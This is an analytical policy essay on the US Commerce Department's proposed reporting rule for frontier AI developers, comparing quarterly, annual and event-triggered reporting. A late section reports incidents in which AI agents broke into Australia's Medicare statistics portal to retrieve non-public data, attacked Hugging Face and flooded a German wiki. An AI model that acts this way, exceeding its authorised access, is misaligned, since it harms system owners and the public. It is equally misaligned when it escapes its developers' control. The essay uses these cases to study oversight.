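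BIS did not publish companies' answers to the January 2024 survey, but SIIA's comments give some idea of the questions. SIIA wanted less emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It warned that outside evaluators are seldom in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release. It also wanted companies to be able to explain that some safeguards belong in the product built around a model rather than in the model. These requests are reasonable, since BIS would learn little from a yes-or-no answer about pausing if a company fixes problems as it finds them.

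All four subjects concern models, but a company could have to report because of a cluster alone, and a cloud provider that had never trained a model would have had little to report about red-team tests. MIRI suggested a fifth subject covering the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters. It wanted an inventory of chips, each cluster's power use, expansion plans, and the share of computing that went to training. It also wanted details of large customers, including some below the threshold, in case a developer was splitting its work between providers to avoid reporting. The executive order already required BIS to collect some of these details, so part of MIRI's request would only have made that requirement explicit.

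Both safety organisations also wanted more information about the models. MIRI proposed asking how much developers use AI to speed up their own research, what they expect future models to be able to do, and who can shut down a dangerous project. BIS already asks companies for forecasts in its surveys, and tells them that it treats the forecasts as speculative and uses them only for aggregate statistics. With only a handful of AI developers, though, aggregates would be of limited use, and officials would want to know what each company expected.

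Chaudhry focused on the red-team results. He wanted BIS to receive anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer, as well as raw data and unusual results that a summary might leave out. He gave the example of 100 biologists testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. On average, they might find that it gives a 10% advantage over other methods, while ten of them find 20%. Reporting only the average would leave out the 20% result, which matters most because one successful attack could be catastrophic.

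The argument for reporting more than an average is strong, but raw data from these tests may include the prompts and answers that made the model dangerous. Chaudhry accepted that companies could not always share raw data, and suggested they report at least the range and distribution of results. These would have been enough in the example of the biologists, and safer to send than the raw data.

### What the reporting interval changes

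Much of the cycle's value lay in notifying officials of a run before it began. Whether they would get that advance notice depended on the interval between notifications, the look-ahead period, and how far ahead the developer planned.

To reveal a run before it starts, a notification date must fall after the developer has made the plan and before the run begins. The start must also lie within the look-ahead period. So if a developer plans a run *p* months ahead and the look-ahead period is *L* months, the useful window before the run is the smaller of *p* and *L*. When notifications are *T* months apart, one is certain to fall in that window only if

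min(*p*, *L*) ≥ *T*.

BIS proposed notifications every three months (*T* = 3), each covering the next six months (*L* = 6). Any run planned at least three months ahead would therefore have appeared in a notification before it started. If notifications came every six months with the same look-ahead period, the developer would have to plan a run at least six months ahead to guarantee this. With annual notifications, a run could be missed however early the developer planned it. For example, a notification on 15 January would cover plans up to 15 July, so it would omit a run starting in August. Extending the look-ahead period to twelve months would close this gap, but only for runs planned at least a year ahead.

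Runs planned at shorter notice might still be reported before they start, depending on the start date. If start dates are spread evenly over the year, a run planned two months ahead has a two-in-three chance of being reported beforehand under quarterly notification, one in three under twice-yearly notification and one in six under annual notification.

For a training run planned at least six months ahead, quarterly notification gives BIS three to six months' warning, because a notification date always falls in the first half of the six-month look-ahead period. Notification twice a year would give anywhere from no warning to six months, reducing the average from four and a half months to three.

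BIS learns from a notification only that a run is coming. To get the company's answers before the run starts, BIS needs time to send its questions and the company needs time to reply. If BIS takes two weeks to send them and the company uses its full 30 days, the exchange takes about a month and a half.

| Notifications | Look-ahead period | Planning needed to guarantee notice before the start | Planning needed to guarantee answers before the start |
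|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| Twice-yearly | 6 months | 6 months | No guarantee |
| Annual | 6 months | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Annual | 12 months | 12 months | No guarantee |

A twice-yearly schedule would need a look-ahead period of seven and a half months to guarantee answers in time, or eight and a half months if companies had the 60 days that CCIA requested. On the quarterly schedule, a 60-day limit would still fit within the original six months, but only for runs planned about five and a half months ahead.

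A longer look-ahead period makes reports less accurate, because plans change. MIRI, which supported the quarterly schedule, acknowledged that rapid progress already makes it hard for developers to know everything they will do in the next six months. A company describing the next twelve months would either list runs that never happen or omit some that do. BIS would then need updates, which would bring back some of the filings that the annual schedule was meant to avoid.

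The interval also determines how large a training run can start and finish between notifications. A developer running H100s at 40% of maximum speed would need about 32,000 of them to reach 10^26 operations in a quarter, but only 16,000 in six months and 8,000 in a year. Chaudhry suggested lowering the cluster threshold from 10^20 to 10^19 operations per second because, by his rough calculation, a cluster at the lower threshold could train a reportable model in about one quarter.

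The reporting interval matters less for clusters. Developing a cluster was a reportable activity, so the duty to report lasted throughout construction. A data centre that took more than a year to build would have appeared in an annual notification before it opened. But if a company bought an existing cluster at short notice, BIS might not have learned of the purchase until the next reporting date.

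### One training run on three calendars

Suppose a developer decides on 1 February to train a model on 32,000 rented H100s, and the run lasts 90 days, from 20 June to 18 September. The cluster is below the threshold, so BIS can learn about this work only through the duty to report training runs. Suppose also that twice-yearly notifications are due on 15 January and 15 July, that annual ones are due on 15 January, and that BIS always sends its questions after two weeks.

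| | Quarterly | Twice-yearly | Annual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notification after the decision | 15 April | 15 July | 15 January, the next year |
| Timing of the notification | 66 days before the run starts | 25 days after it starts | 119 days after it ends |
| BIS sends its questions | 29 April | 29 July | 29 January |
| Answers due | 29 May | 28 August | 28 February |
| Timing of the answers | 22 days before the run starts | 21 days before it ends | 163 days after it ends |

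Under the quarterly schedule, officials have about three weeks to read the answers before training begins. They cannot order the developer to wait, but as Steptoe pointed out, companies might choose to review their practices in response to BIS's questions. Under the twice-yearly schedule, the answers arrive during training, which may be early enough for officials to ask about tests before release. Under the annual schedule, the developer may already have released the model by the time the answers arrive. If the regulation is read narrowly, the developer might even leave the run out of its annual notification, since the run would no longer be planned.

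A twelve-month look-ahead period would not have helped here, because on 15 January the developer had not yet decided to train the model and so had nothing to report.

Small changes to the dates can make the schedules equivalent. If the developer had decided on 10 January, it would have reported the run on 15 January under all three schedules, five months before the run started. With an annual deadline of 15 April, it would also have reported the original run in time. But a developer that decided on 10 January to start a run on 20 August would have reported it on 15 April under the quarterly schedule and on 15 July under the twice-yearly one. With an annual deadline of 15 January, it would have reported the run in advance only if the look-ahead period were longer than seven months.

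Developers have some control over the decision date, so a company can keep a run out of the next notification by postponing formal approval until the day after it. MIRI worried that developers might start risky runs just after a report, which is one reason it wanted extra reports between the regular dates. Such a run could go unreported for up to about three months on a quarterly schedule and about a year on an annual one.

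### Who could see the answers

The answers would have revealed what a company planned to train, where it kept its weights and how it protected them. Section 705 bans disclosure if the government considers the information confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. BIS treats every survey response as confidential, so companies need not ask. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, can lift this protection by making the national defence finding the Act requires. Anyone who wilfully breaks the ban faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to supply the information.

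"Confidential" has a narrower meaning here than in the classification system for national security secrets. BIS's 2015 survey rule defines the term by reference to section 705 and distinguishes the two uses. The label restricts who may receive the information but does not by itself require BIS to keep it on the systems that hold classified material.

All three trade associations also wanted BIS to address the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. FOIA's Exemption 3 allows an agency to withhold records that another law protects from disclosure. The Commerce Department used section 705's confidentiality clause this way four times in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3*.

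The law is less certain than that practice suggests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026), which lists laws that courts have accepted as grounds for withholding records, includes the corresponding clause for export licence applications but not this clause. The omission may mean only that no court has considered the question, and companies could probably also rely on FOIA's separate exemption for confidential business information. An explicit statement from BIS would have told companies how it intended to handle requests, although it could not have bound a court.

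### How to send and store them

BIS recognised that the information would be "extremely sensitive" and asked commenters how to collect and store it. It proposed receiving the notifications by ordinary email. SIIA objected that people often encrypt an attachment and then send the password in a separate email, so anyone who broke into the mailbox would have both the file and the password. It suggested a secure website modelled on the one the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses to collect statements about software security. It also wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict limits on who could open or copy them.

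The proposal required email only for notifications and affirmations. BIS was to specify how companies should send the detailed answers. It generally runs its surveys on an electronic system, so the most sensitive material might not have been emailed. But even a brief notification could reveal that a company was planning a training run worth more than $100 million within six months, which would interest competitors and foreign intelligence services.

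CCIA wanted the rule to set out BIS's security procedures and a standard for collecting no more data than necessary. MIRI agreed that BIS should protect the reports carefully, but argued that their sensitivity did not justify requiring less information. It proposed three levels of protection. The strictest level would cover secret training methods, the location of weights and cybersecurity details. Results of tests for dangerous abilities could go to selected agencies such as the AI Safety Institute, and low-risk general information could circulate more freely.

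The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also wanted BIS to pass on information that other organisations needed for safety or security. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended clear criteria for who should receive what, and suggested that BIS might eventually sort and distribute such reports as a clearing house. Section 705 makes this difficult because it restricts disclosure without saying whether that includes sharing with another agency. Sharing with anyone outside government would almost certainly need the Under Secretary's finding. BIS would have had to settle these questions before an emergency, when a warning about a dangerous model might need to reach another agency within hours.

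More sharing also creates more copies to protect. In *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the law firm Hinckley Allen asked how the government would protect the data from foreign hackers, especially Chinese ones, and cited Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two hacking campaigns that US officials attribute to China. A spy who wants to know how several leading developers protect their weights must normally get into each company's systems, but if all of them report to BIS, one successful attack on BIS could be enough.

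The risk of theft is a serious objection to collecting detailed security plans, but a weaker objection to collecting them quarterly. Four filings a year carry more risk than one because each creates another message that could be intercepted and another copy to store. But security arrangements change slowly and most later reports would contain only updates, so a thief who broke into an archive of annual reports would still find most of the same secrets, though slightly older. BIS could reduce the risk more by keeping the most sensitive details out of the archive than by collecting reports less often. Section 705 lets officials inspect records and premises, so they could have read a company's security plans at its offices and taken away only a brief assessment.

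## The case for annual or twice-yearly reports

The trade associations raised the risk of theft mainly as a reason for BIS to store reports carefully. They asked for fewer reports mainly because of the work involved.

### Who asked for what

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from every part of the economy, recommended that companies report only once a year. CCIA and SIIA both asked for twice-yearly or annual reports. CCIA represents companies in computing, the internet, information technology and telecommunications. SIIA's members include software companies, AI developers, academic publishers, education companies and providers of financial information.

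None of the three associations said how many of its members would have had to report. BIS expected at most 15 companies to report, so nearly all of SIIA's roughly 400 members would have had nothing to file. The associations may still have been right about the burden, but the member experience they cited could have come from only a few companies.

*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock's (2024) commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes comments from two developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer BIS's questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure and verify that safe, reliable and effective AI remains available. Bullock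 mentions no request from OpenAI about how often to report.

Anthropic's request deserves some weight because the company would very probably have had to report, and because neither it nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Google, Microsoft and Amazon may have filed comments, but none are easy to find online. It is also unclear from Bullock's account whether Meta or Nvidia commented.

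Some critics of the proposal did not ask for a different reporting schedule. The Center for Data Innovation objected to the compute thresholds but not to quarterly filing. Mozilla asked for a six-month cycle only for updating the thresholds. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the DPA is an emergency statute and that BIS should not use it this way, an objection that annual reports would not have met.

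All these documents are public comments, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 does not count a written response to a Federal Register notice as a lobbying contact. A paid lobbyist's meeting with senior Commerce officials about a proposed rule generally does count, and the lobbyist's firm or employer must list the issue in a regular disclosure. These disclosures give the issue, the agency and the money involved, but not the client's position, so even one that named this rule would not show whether the client wanted annual or twice-yearly reports. Lobbyists file quarterly, because Congress replaced their twice-yearly schedule in 2007.

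### What 5,000 hours means

BIS estimated in the Federal Register notice that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, but it did not explain how it reached that figure. All three associations divided it by 15 companies to get about 333 hours a year per company, or 83 hours per quarterly filing, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person.

BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours and expected at most 15 companies to report, which implies an average of at least 333 hours per company. The average would be 500 hours if ten companies had to report and 1,000 if five did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected each company to need. BIS may therefore have had a higher figure in mind than the one its critics attacked.

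The associations all considered 333 hours too low. CCIA, citing industry experience, wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA, citing its members' experience, wrote that quarterly reporting takes considerably more time than BIS estimated. The Chamber cited a survey of its members. None of them gave an alternative number of hours or said how many companies had supplied information. Companies that had completed BIS's January 2024 survey must have had some idea of how long it took. Either the associations or BIS could have asked them, and a few anonymous figures would have been a useful test of the estimate.

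The Chamber's best support for its claim is its list of the people who would have to contribute: the teams that manage computing infrastructure, build models, and evaluate and red-team them, the business staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support them all. Split equally among these five groups, 83 hours is about 17 hours each. That seems too little for a quarter in which a company has finished a large model and must explain months of tests, though it may be more than enough for a quiet quarter. BIS's estimate was probably too low for the busiest developers, but nobody has shown by how much.

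Reporting would cost a company of this kind little even if the estimate were far too low. If the true figure were ten times as high, at 3,333 hours per company, the work would take fewer than two full-time employees and cost about $670,000 a year at an assumed $200 an hour. Renting the chips for one training run at the threshold costs $140 million to $210 million, so reporting would add less than half of one per cent. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the quarterly schedule, also considered compliance costs minimal beside the cost of developing large models or running clusters.

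Reporting takes technical experts' time as well as money. A developer can hire another lawyer fairly easily, but only a few people can explain what a particular red-team test found, and they may be needed to test the next model. The Chamber's complaint about experts' time is therefore stronger than a complaint about expense would be.

Bullock, by contrast, understates the work involved when he describes the rule as requiring little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That is true of the notification, but most of the work would have come afterwards, in answering BIS's questions.

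### What fewer filings would save

Some of the work of reporting depends on what the company has done, so halving the number of reports cuts the work by less than half. A developer that trains two large models in a year has to describe two training runs and two sets of test results, whether it files one report or four.

Let *E* be the hours a company needs each year to describe these events, and *F* the extra hours that each filing takes, for example to contact every team, have lawyers review the text and deal with corrections. With *n* filings a year, the total is

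*E* + *nF*.

The savings depend on how the hours divide between *E* and *F*. BIS gave no breakdown, so the figures below are illustrative. They all start from 333 hours a year under quarterly filing.

| Extra hours per filing (*F*) | Hours for describing events (*E*) | Quarterly total | Twice-yearly total | Annual total | Saving from annual filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253 | 333 | 293 | 273 | 18% |
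| 50 | 133 | 333 | 233 | 183 | 45% |
| 83 | 0 | 333 | 167 | 83 | 75% |

The hours fall in proportion to the number of filings only in the last row, where a company does all the work again for each filing. That could happen if BIS asked for complete answers to the same long questionnaire every quarter. But if BIS asked only for changes, as it planned to do with companies that had completed its January survey, the first row would be more accurate.

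Annual filing might also make each event take longer to describe, because staff would have to reconstruct decisions from up to a year earlier, and some of the people who made them might have left. Companies that already keep good records would have less trouble.

A short notice that nothing has changed would reduce the work without changing the schedule. BIS promised this option in the preamble but left it out of the proposed regulation. Suppose a company reported in April that it would start a training run in September, and its plans had not changed by July. The planned run would still have been reportable, so the regulation would have required another notification, and the company would have received another set of questions.

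Filing a short notice when nothing has changed could save more time than moving to annual reports, assuming a full filing takes 83 hours and the notice takes five, mostly to check with each team.

| Quarters with something new to report | Hours a year without the short notice | Hours a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 98 |
| 2 | 333 | 176 |
| 4 | 333 | 333 |

On the same assumption, a single annual report would take at least 83 hours, so a company with one eventful quarter would save at most 15 hours by switching from quarterly reports with the short notice to annual reports. The short notice would save no time for a company with something new to report every quarter, but officials would also have the most reason to want that company's reports promptly.

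For this to work, BIS would have to define what counts as a change. Large companies add chips and adjust their security all the time, so if every adjustment counted, they would have something to report every quarter. BIS could, for example, ignore cluster growth below a certain percentage but still require companies to report any newly planned training run above the threshold.

The burden also depends on how long companies have to answer the government's questions. With four rounds of questions a year and 30 days to answer each, a company could be working on answers for about 120 days, or a third of the year. Under the 60-day limit that CCIA wanted, four rounds would take up to 240 days. CCIA also suggested twice-yearly reports, which would bring the total back to 120. Companies that want longer deadlines therefore have another reason to want fewer reports.

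Consistent questions from different authorities might help developers as much as fewer deadlines. SIIA asked BIS to align its requirements with those being developed elsewhere, including the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. A developer that could give several authorities the same description of its tests would save time under any of the proposed schedules.

### How much changes between reports

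CCIA said that reporting once or twice a year would be enough to capture developments. It did not specify which developments, and the claim is much more plausible for some of BIS's questions than for others.

The owner of a model's weights may stay the same for years, a company's data centres don't move, and its basic security arrangements usually change slowly. The government would miss little by getting a report on these once a year, provided the company also had to report a sale or a serious breach when it happened.

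Training plans and test results can change within weeks. Some safety organisations thought even the quarterly schedule was too slow, and IAPS warned that it might miss rapid breakthroughs.

The associations also treated annual and twice-yearly reports as near substitutes, even though annual reports would leave half the year uncovered under BIS's six-month look-ahead period. Neither CCIA nor SIIA proposed a longer period to fill that gap. Anthropic's request for twice-yearly reports, which would leave no gap, was therefore a much smaller change than the Chamber's request for annual ones.

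### The effect on start-ups

SIIA feared that frequent reports would be especially hard on "emerging start-ups and businesses eager to leverage AI", including those that serve national security agencies. Most such businesses would never have had to report, because a start-up that builds a product on another company's model does no training run near 10^26 operations and does not need a cluster of 100,000 chips. Encode Justice supported the proposed rule partly because it did not expect the rule to cover small entities, and BIS formally certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of them.

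BIS's reasoning has a gap, though. A new AI laboratory with a hundred employees, hundreds of millions of dollars from investors and no revenue would count as small by BIS's measure but could cross the threshold.

For a laboratory of that size, 333 hours is about 0.2% of the staff's annual working time. If the true figure is ten times higher, the share is nearly 2%, which would be noticeable but probably not crippling. The burden would be heavier for a small company, which may have one lawyer and a handful of people who understand its tests, than for a large company that can assign the job to a compliance department.

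The case for relief from quarterly reporting is stronger for a start-up that has plans but no money yet, since it might have to revise its notification every quarter as talks with investors proceed. BIS could solve this by defining a plan more precisely, for instance as a training run for which the company has reserved computing power. Start-ups would then not have to report runs they only hope to carry out, and the largest developers would still have to report just as often.

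BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow as AI developed, but said updating the thresholds might limit the increase. If BIS left the thresholds unchanged, SIIA's concern would become more serious.

### Whether BIS could read the reports

The associations also argued that frequent reports would burden the government. CCIA wrote that BIS would have to review large amounts of information rapidly, and SIIA warned that the volume could be overwhelming and make the data less useful.

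Fifteen companies filing quarterly would have sent BIS 60 sets of answers a year, compared with 30 if they filed twice a year and 15 if they filed annually. If officials spent as long reading the 60 sets as BIS expected companies to spend writing them, the reading would take 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time employees. If both the writing and the reading took ten times as long, BIS would need 25 employees. Both figures are probably too high, because reading is normally quicker than writing, but 25 employees would be a serious commitment for an office that also surveys other industries.

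BIS would write the questions, however, so it could control much of the volume. SIIA made its point about excessive data while discussing the survey's scope, and it proposed asking only for what national security required. Fewer reports would not necessarily mean less to read. An annual schedule would deliver a year's material from every company at about the same time, which a small staff might find harder to handle than four smaller batches.

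Expertise is a harder problem than the volume of reports. Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement that the reports would build on the bureau's "long history" of surveying the defence industrial base. But Bullock points out that those surveys were mostly one-off studies, each ending in a long assessment of an industry, and that BIS had last assessed the AI industry in 1994. Staff who are good at compiling figures on employment and supply chains may not be able to tell whether a developer has tested a model properly.

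Supporters of the proposal recognised this. The Center for AI Policy considered it crucial that BIS have enough resources and that departments communicate, and suggested regular meetings with the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to learn which developments mattered to the armed forces. Bullock expected BIS to learn what it needed to know by collecting reports and working out what they meant. On that view, quarterly reports have an advantage, because officials who see each company's answers four times a year should learn faster than those who see them once a year.

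Officials can learn from companies' answers only if BIS has enough staff to study them. In April 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* reported that the administration had decided to cut the agency's budget for that fiscal year by 10.5%. That figure doesn't show whether the survey office lost staff, and later budgets may have been larger. Still, it would be unwise to design a reporting rule that depends on BIS hiring more analysts. However, BIS's November 2026 export rule requires some companies to report monthly, so any shortage has not led the agency to conclude that companies should report rarely.

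If BIS could not read quarterly answers, it could keep the quarterly notifications and send detailed questions only about new or unusual activities. The proposal did not clearly allow this, since it stated that every company notifying BIS of reportable activities would receive questions. Changing that sentence would have reduced the work for both BIS and the companies while preserving advance notice of training runs.

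### Whether BIS justified quarterly reports

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and CCIA complained, with some reason, that BIS had not sufficiently justified a quarterly schedule. BIS defended the schedule in one sentence of its Federal Register notice, saying that it would give the government timely information and that a regular calendar would help companies plan and ease their burden. An annual calendar would also help companies plan. BIS did not compare the quarterly schedule with others or identify a decision that officials would make badly if they had to wait six months for the information.

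The legal purpose BIS relied on makes the weakness greater, because much of what it needed to know about industry's capacity to support the national defence changes slowly. An official deciding whether to subsidise more AI development needs to know how many companies are capable of it, but probably doesn't need a new count every three months. An annual survey might well be enough.

BIS could have made a better argument for a shorter interval by pointing to the safety and security information it also wanted, because officials need that information while the developer can still act on it. But requests for that information are also the hardest to justify under the DPA, which may be one reason BIS did not press the argument.

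The associations did not justify their own schedules much better. The Chamber did not explain why one report a year would be enough for the government. CCIA and SIIA each offered a choice between two schedules without discussing what officials would lose under either. BIS had invited comments on the frequency and on "alternatives for achieving timely reporting", so a company or association could have proposed annual reports and immediate notice of any large new training run. This would have addressed the workload without leaving BIS to discover a model months after the developer had finished it.

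## The case for quarterly reports and for reports between them

BIS gave two reasons in the Federal Register for a quarterly schedule: timely information and regular dates. These conflict to some extent, because a fixed calendar delays reports of anything that happens between dates. Quarterly dates were a compromise. Companies would know their deadlines well in advance, and officials would wait at most about three months to hear of something new, plus the month or more that questions and answers take.

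A fixed date has other advantages that BIS did not mention. Officials know when to expect an email, so they notice if it doesn't come. If a rule requires reports only after certain events, silence may mean that nothing has happened or that the company has failed to report. A deadline also gives someone at the company a reason to check with every team, including teams that hadn't realised they had anything to report.

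Frequent reports also keep safety information current. A developer can retrain a model or change its safeguards within weeks, so a year-old test result may describe a model that nobody uses anymore.

### What the safety organisations asked for

MIRI considered the quarterly schedule generally appropriate and said that a reporting frequency "below six months" would be insufficient. The wording is awkward, but it seems to rule out annual reports but not twice-yearly ones. If so, MIRI and Anthropic were closer on the schedule than one might expect.

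MIRI also wanted companies to report, within about one business week, significant unplanned developments that occur between the quarterly dates. Its example was a company that unexpectedly decides to train a model above the threshold after sending a notification that didn't mention the run. Three other organisations made similar requests, with different triggers and deadlines.

| Organisation | What would trigger a report between dates | Deadline | Separate channel for staff |
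|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Significant unplanned developments and departures from stated plans | About one business week | Not proposed |
| Future of Life Institute | Dangerous capabilities that the company's plans gave no reason to expect | One week from discovery | Confidential |
| Palisade Research | Major capability improvements with imminent implications for national defence | Five days | Protected, anonymous or both |
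| IAPS | Sudden breakthroughs | None stated | Voluntary, and open to third parties |

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, also wanted each company to forecast when it or its competitors would develop models with certain dangerous abilities, and suggested a short summary form for non-technical readers. On behalf of the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry asked companies to include any unexpected capability in the next quarterly report, even if they had already reported it separately, to keep the quarterly series complete.

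IAPS wanted BIS to be able to request reports outside the schedule. BIS could have used its general survey power for this, but an explicit provision would have been quicker, and companies would have known what to expect.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, took no position on timing in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), which concentrated on the test results that companies would report. BIS's preamble named four kinds of test, on subjects from biological weapons to self-replication, but the proposed regulation left them out. METR wanted the regulation to include them, for companies that had carried out such tests. It also found a drafting mistake in the proposal, which asked what companies had done to "improve performance" on red-team tests. If a test measures how well a model helps someone make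 a weapon, a higher score is worse.

METR suggested specific measures, such as how much better people do at planning a biological attack with a model's help than without it, and how often testers get past the model's safeguards. It also suggested surveying a developer's employees on how much they expect AI progress to speed up over the next year. Standard measures would make frequent reports more useful, because officials could compare each quarter's results with the previous quarter's.

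### How quickly a report goes out of date

By Epoch AI's count, the lead on its index of general capability changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times between annual reports, three or four times between twice-yearly reports, and about twice between quarterly reports.

The index ranks models by test scores, and officials can follow it without requiring reports. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and a high general score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The index does show how soon a description of the most capable models becomes outdated, but if that takes seven weeks, even a quarterly report is outdated for much of the quarter. The figures therefore support reports tied to events more strongly than they support quarterly reports over twice-yearly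 ones.

MIRI wanted the reporting interval to be proportional to the typical length of a large training run. Quarterly reports would suit runs of about three months, and if typical runs shortened to a month, companies would report monthly. Faster clusters don't necessarily shorten runs, because a developer can use the extra speed to train a larger model in the same time. MIRI also expected run length to become a worse guide to how often companies should report as developers gained more from computation after training and from using AI in their own research.

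It suggested that BIS also track how accurately companies predict their next six months. BIS could then test the schedule by comparing each notification with what the company later reported doing. If large runs often began without appearing in an earlier notification, BIS would need a shorter interval or reports in between.

### Choosing the trigger

An event-triggered report is due within a set time after a specified event. The rule must define the event, which is where most of the difficulty lies. It must also specify how long the developer has to report, when that time starts, who receives the report, and what it must contain at minimum.

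A new training run is the easiest event to define, because the company decides when to begin and can estimate the compute beforehand. The report would be most useful if it were due soon after the decision rather than after the start. If it were due within a week of the decision, a developer that decided on 16 April, just after a quarterly notification, to begin a run on 1 May would have to tell BIS by 23 April, eight days before training began. For the run that a developer planned on 1 February and started on 20 June, BIS would have 132 days' warning, twice the 66 days it would get from quarterly notifications. A developer would gain nothing by postponing its decision until after a quarterly date, because the report would still be due within a week of the decision.

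Reserving computing power would again be a reasonable test of when the company has decided, because it leaves a record.

A dangerous capability found in testing is closer to what officials care about, but harder to define. Chaudhry's trigger covers only capabilities that the company had no reason to expect from its planned activities, so a company that predicted almost everything in its quarterly report would have little to report early. A better trigger would be a test result above a level set in advance, whether or not the company expected it. METR's measures could supply some of those levels, although METR proposed them only as content for reports and expected better tests to replace them. This trigger works only if companies run the tests, so the rule would need to require them at particular stages of development.

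Among security breaches, the theft of a model's weights most needs to be reported quickly. The company can't get the weights back, but officials may be able to trace the thief or warn other developers about the method of attack. Attempted break-ins are so common that requiring a report of each one would be useless, so the trigger would have to be intruders gaining access to weights, secret training methods or the systems that protect them.

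A change of plan is different because it makes sense as a trigger only if the company has already reported a plan in a quarterly report. Developers revise their plans constantly, and most revisions are of no interest to the government. BIS could limit the duty to a new run above the threshold, a run that starts more than a month early, or one that grows by more than a stated percentage. These reports would make the six-month look-ahead more reliable.

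The deadline for reporting an unplanned event usually has to run from when the company discovers it, since nobody can report what they don't know. Regulators then have to decide whose knowledge counts, because an engineer may see something odd in a log weeks before a manager agrees that it was a breach. BIS's proposal defined "knowledge" as the export rules do, although none of its reporting duties used the word. That definition covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and it lets officials infer awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. It would suit a reporting deadline because a company couldn't postpone the deadline by delaying its own investigation.

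### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 breach in Australia shows how much delay a deadline can remove. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, the AI agent involved was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. An AI agent is a model that can use software and websites to carry out a task, and this one was researching medical spending. On 18 June, US time, after failing to get non-public data from another government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

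Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began a large review of its agents' behaviour after some of them attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

For about the first eight weeks of the twelve-week delay, as far as the documents show, nobody at OpenAI had noticed the breach. For at least another four, the company knew but did not tell the agency. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period.

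Suppose OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the reporting rule covered incidents like this one, and BIS sent its questions two weeks after each notification. The dates would then have been as follows.

| Rule | Report due | Compared with the notice of 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Five days from discovery | 17 August | 24 days earlier |
| One week from discovery | 19 August | 22 days earlier |
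| Answers to questions following the 15 July notification | 28 August | 13 days earlier |
| Next quarterly notification | 15 October | 35 days later |
| Next twice-yearly or annual notification, if due in January | 15 January 2027 | 127 days later |

The quarterly schedule would have helped only by luck. OpenAI did not know about the breach on 15 July, and the Australians had known for weeks by 15 October. The answers due on 28 August might have included it, but only if BIS had asked about unauthorised actions by agents. If OpenAI had found the breach in September, those answers would not have included it.

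BIS would also have been the wrong recipient, because the agency that needed the information was in Canberra and section 705 restricts what BIS can pass on. OpenAI reported that its model could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, so someone else might have been able to do the same. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI documented the problem. Any deadline for this kind of incident should therefore require the company to report directly to the owner of the affected system as well as to its own government.

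Sending the email sooner would have helped little if no one read it promptly. Information Age's timeline shows that OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and initially rated the incident low-impact. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. A government that sets a deadline of a few days needs someone monitoring its contact point at all hours and a list of who else to notify.

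The 2024 safety proposals might not have covered the breach either, even if they had been law. Palisade's trigger was a major improvement in capability, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later described the breach as "not super-sophisticated". Chaudhry's trigger also concerned capabilities. MIRI's trigger, "significant, unanticipated developments", is broad enough to cover the breach, but MIRI's examples are about training. All three were mainly worried that a model would become more dangerous between reports, and paid less attention to what an existing model might do on the internet while its developer was testing or using it.

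Delays of this kind are common. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months afterwards, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI has admitted it often waited until it could report several cases together, or added them to the documents that accompany a new model. Quarterly deadlines alone could encourage the same habit by giving companies a legal reason to save incidents for the next filing.

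### Vague triggers and too many reports

Companies can reasonably object that words such as "significant", "major" and "unforeseen" leave unclear what they must report. Even rules that define incidents more precisely leave gaps. In 2026 OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with their own messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that this was neither a security breach nor serious harm, the two categories with deadlines in the European Union's code of practice.

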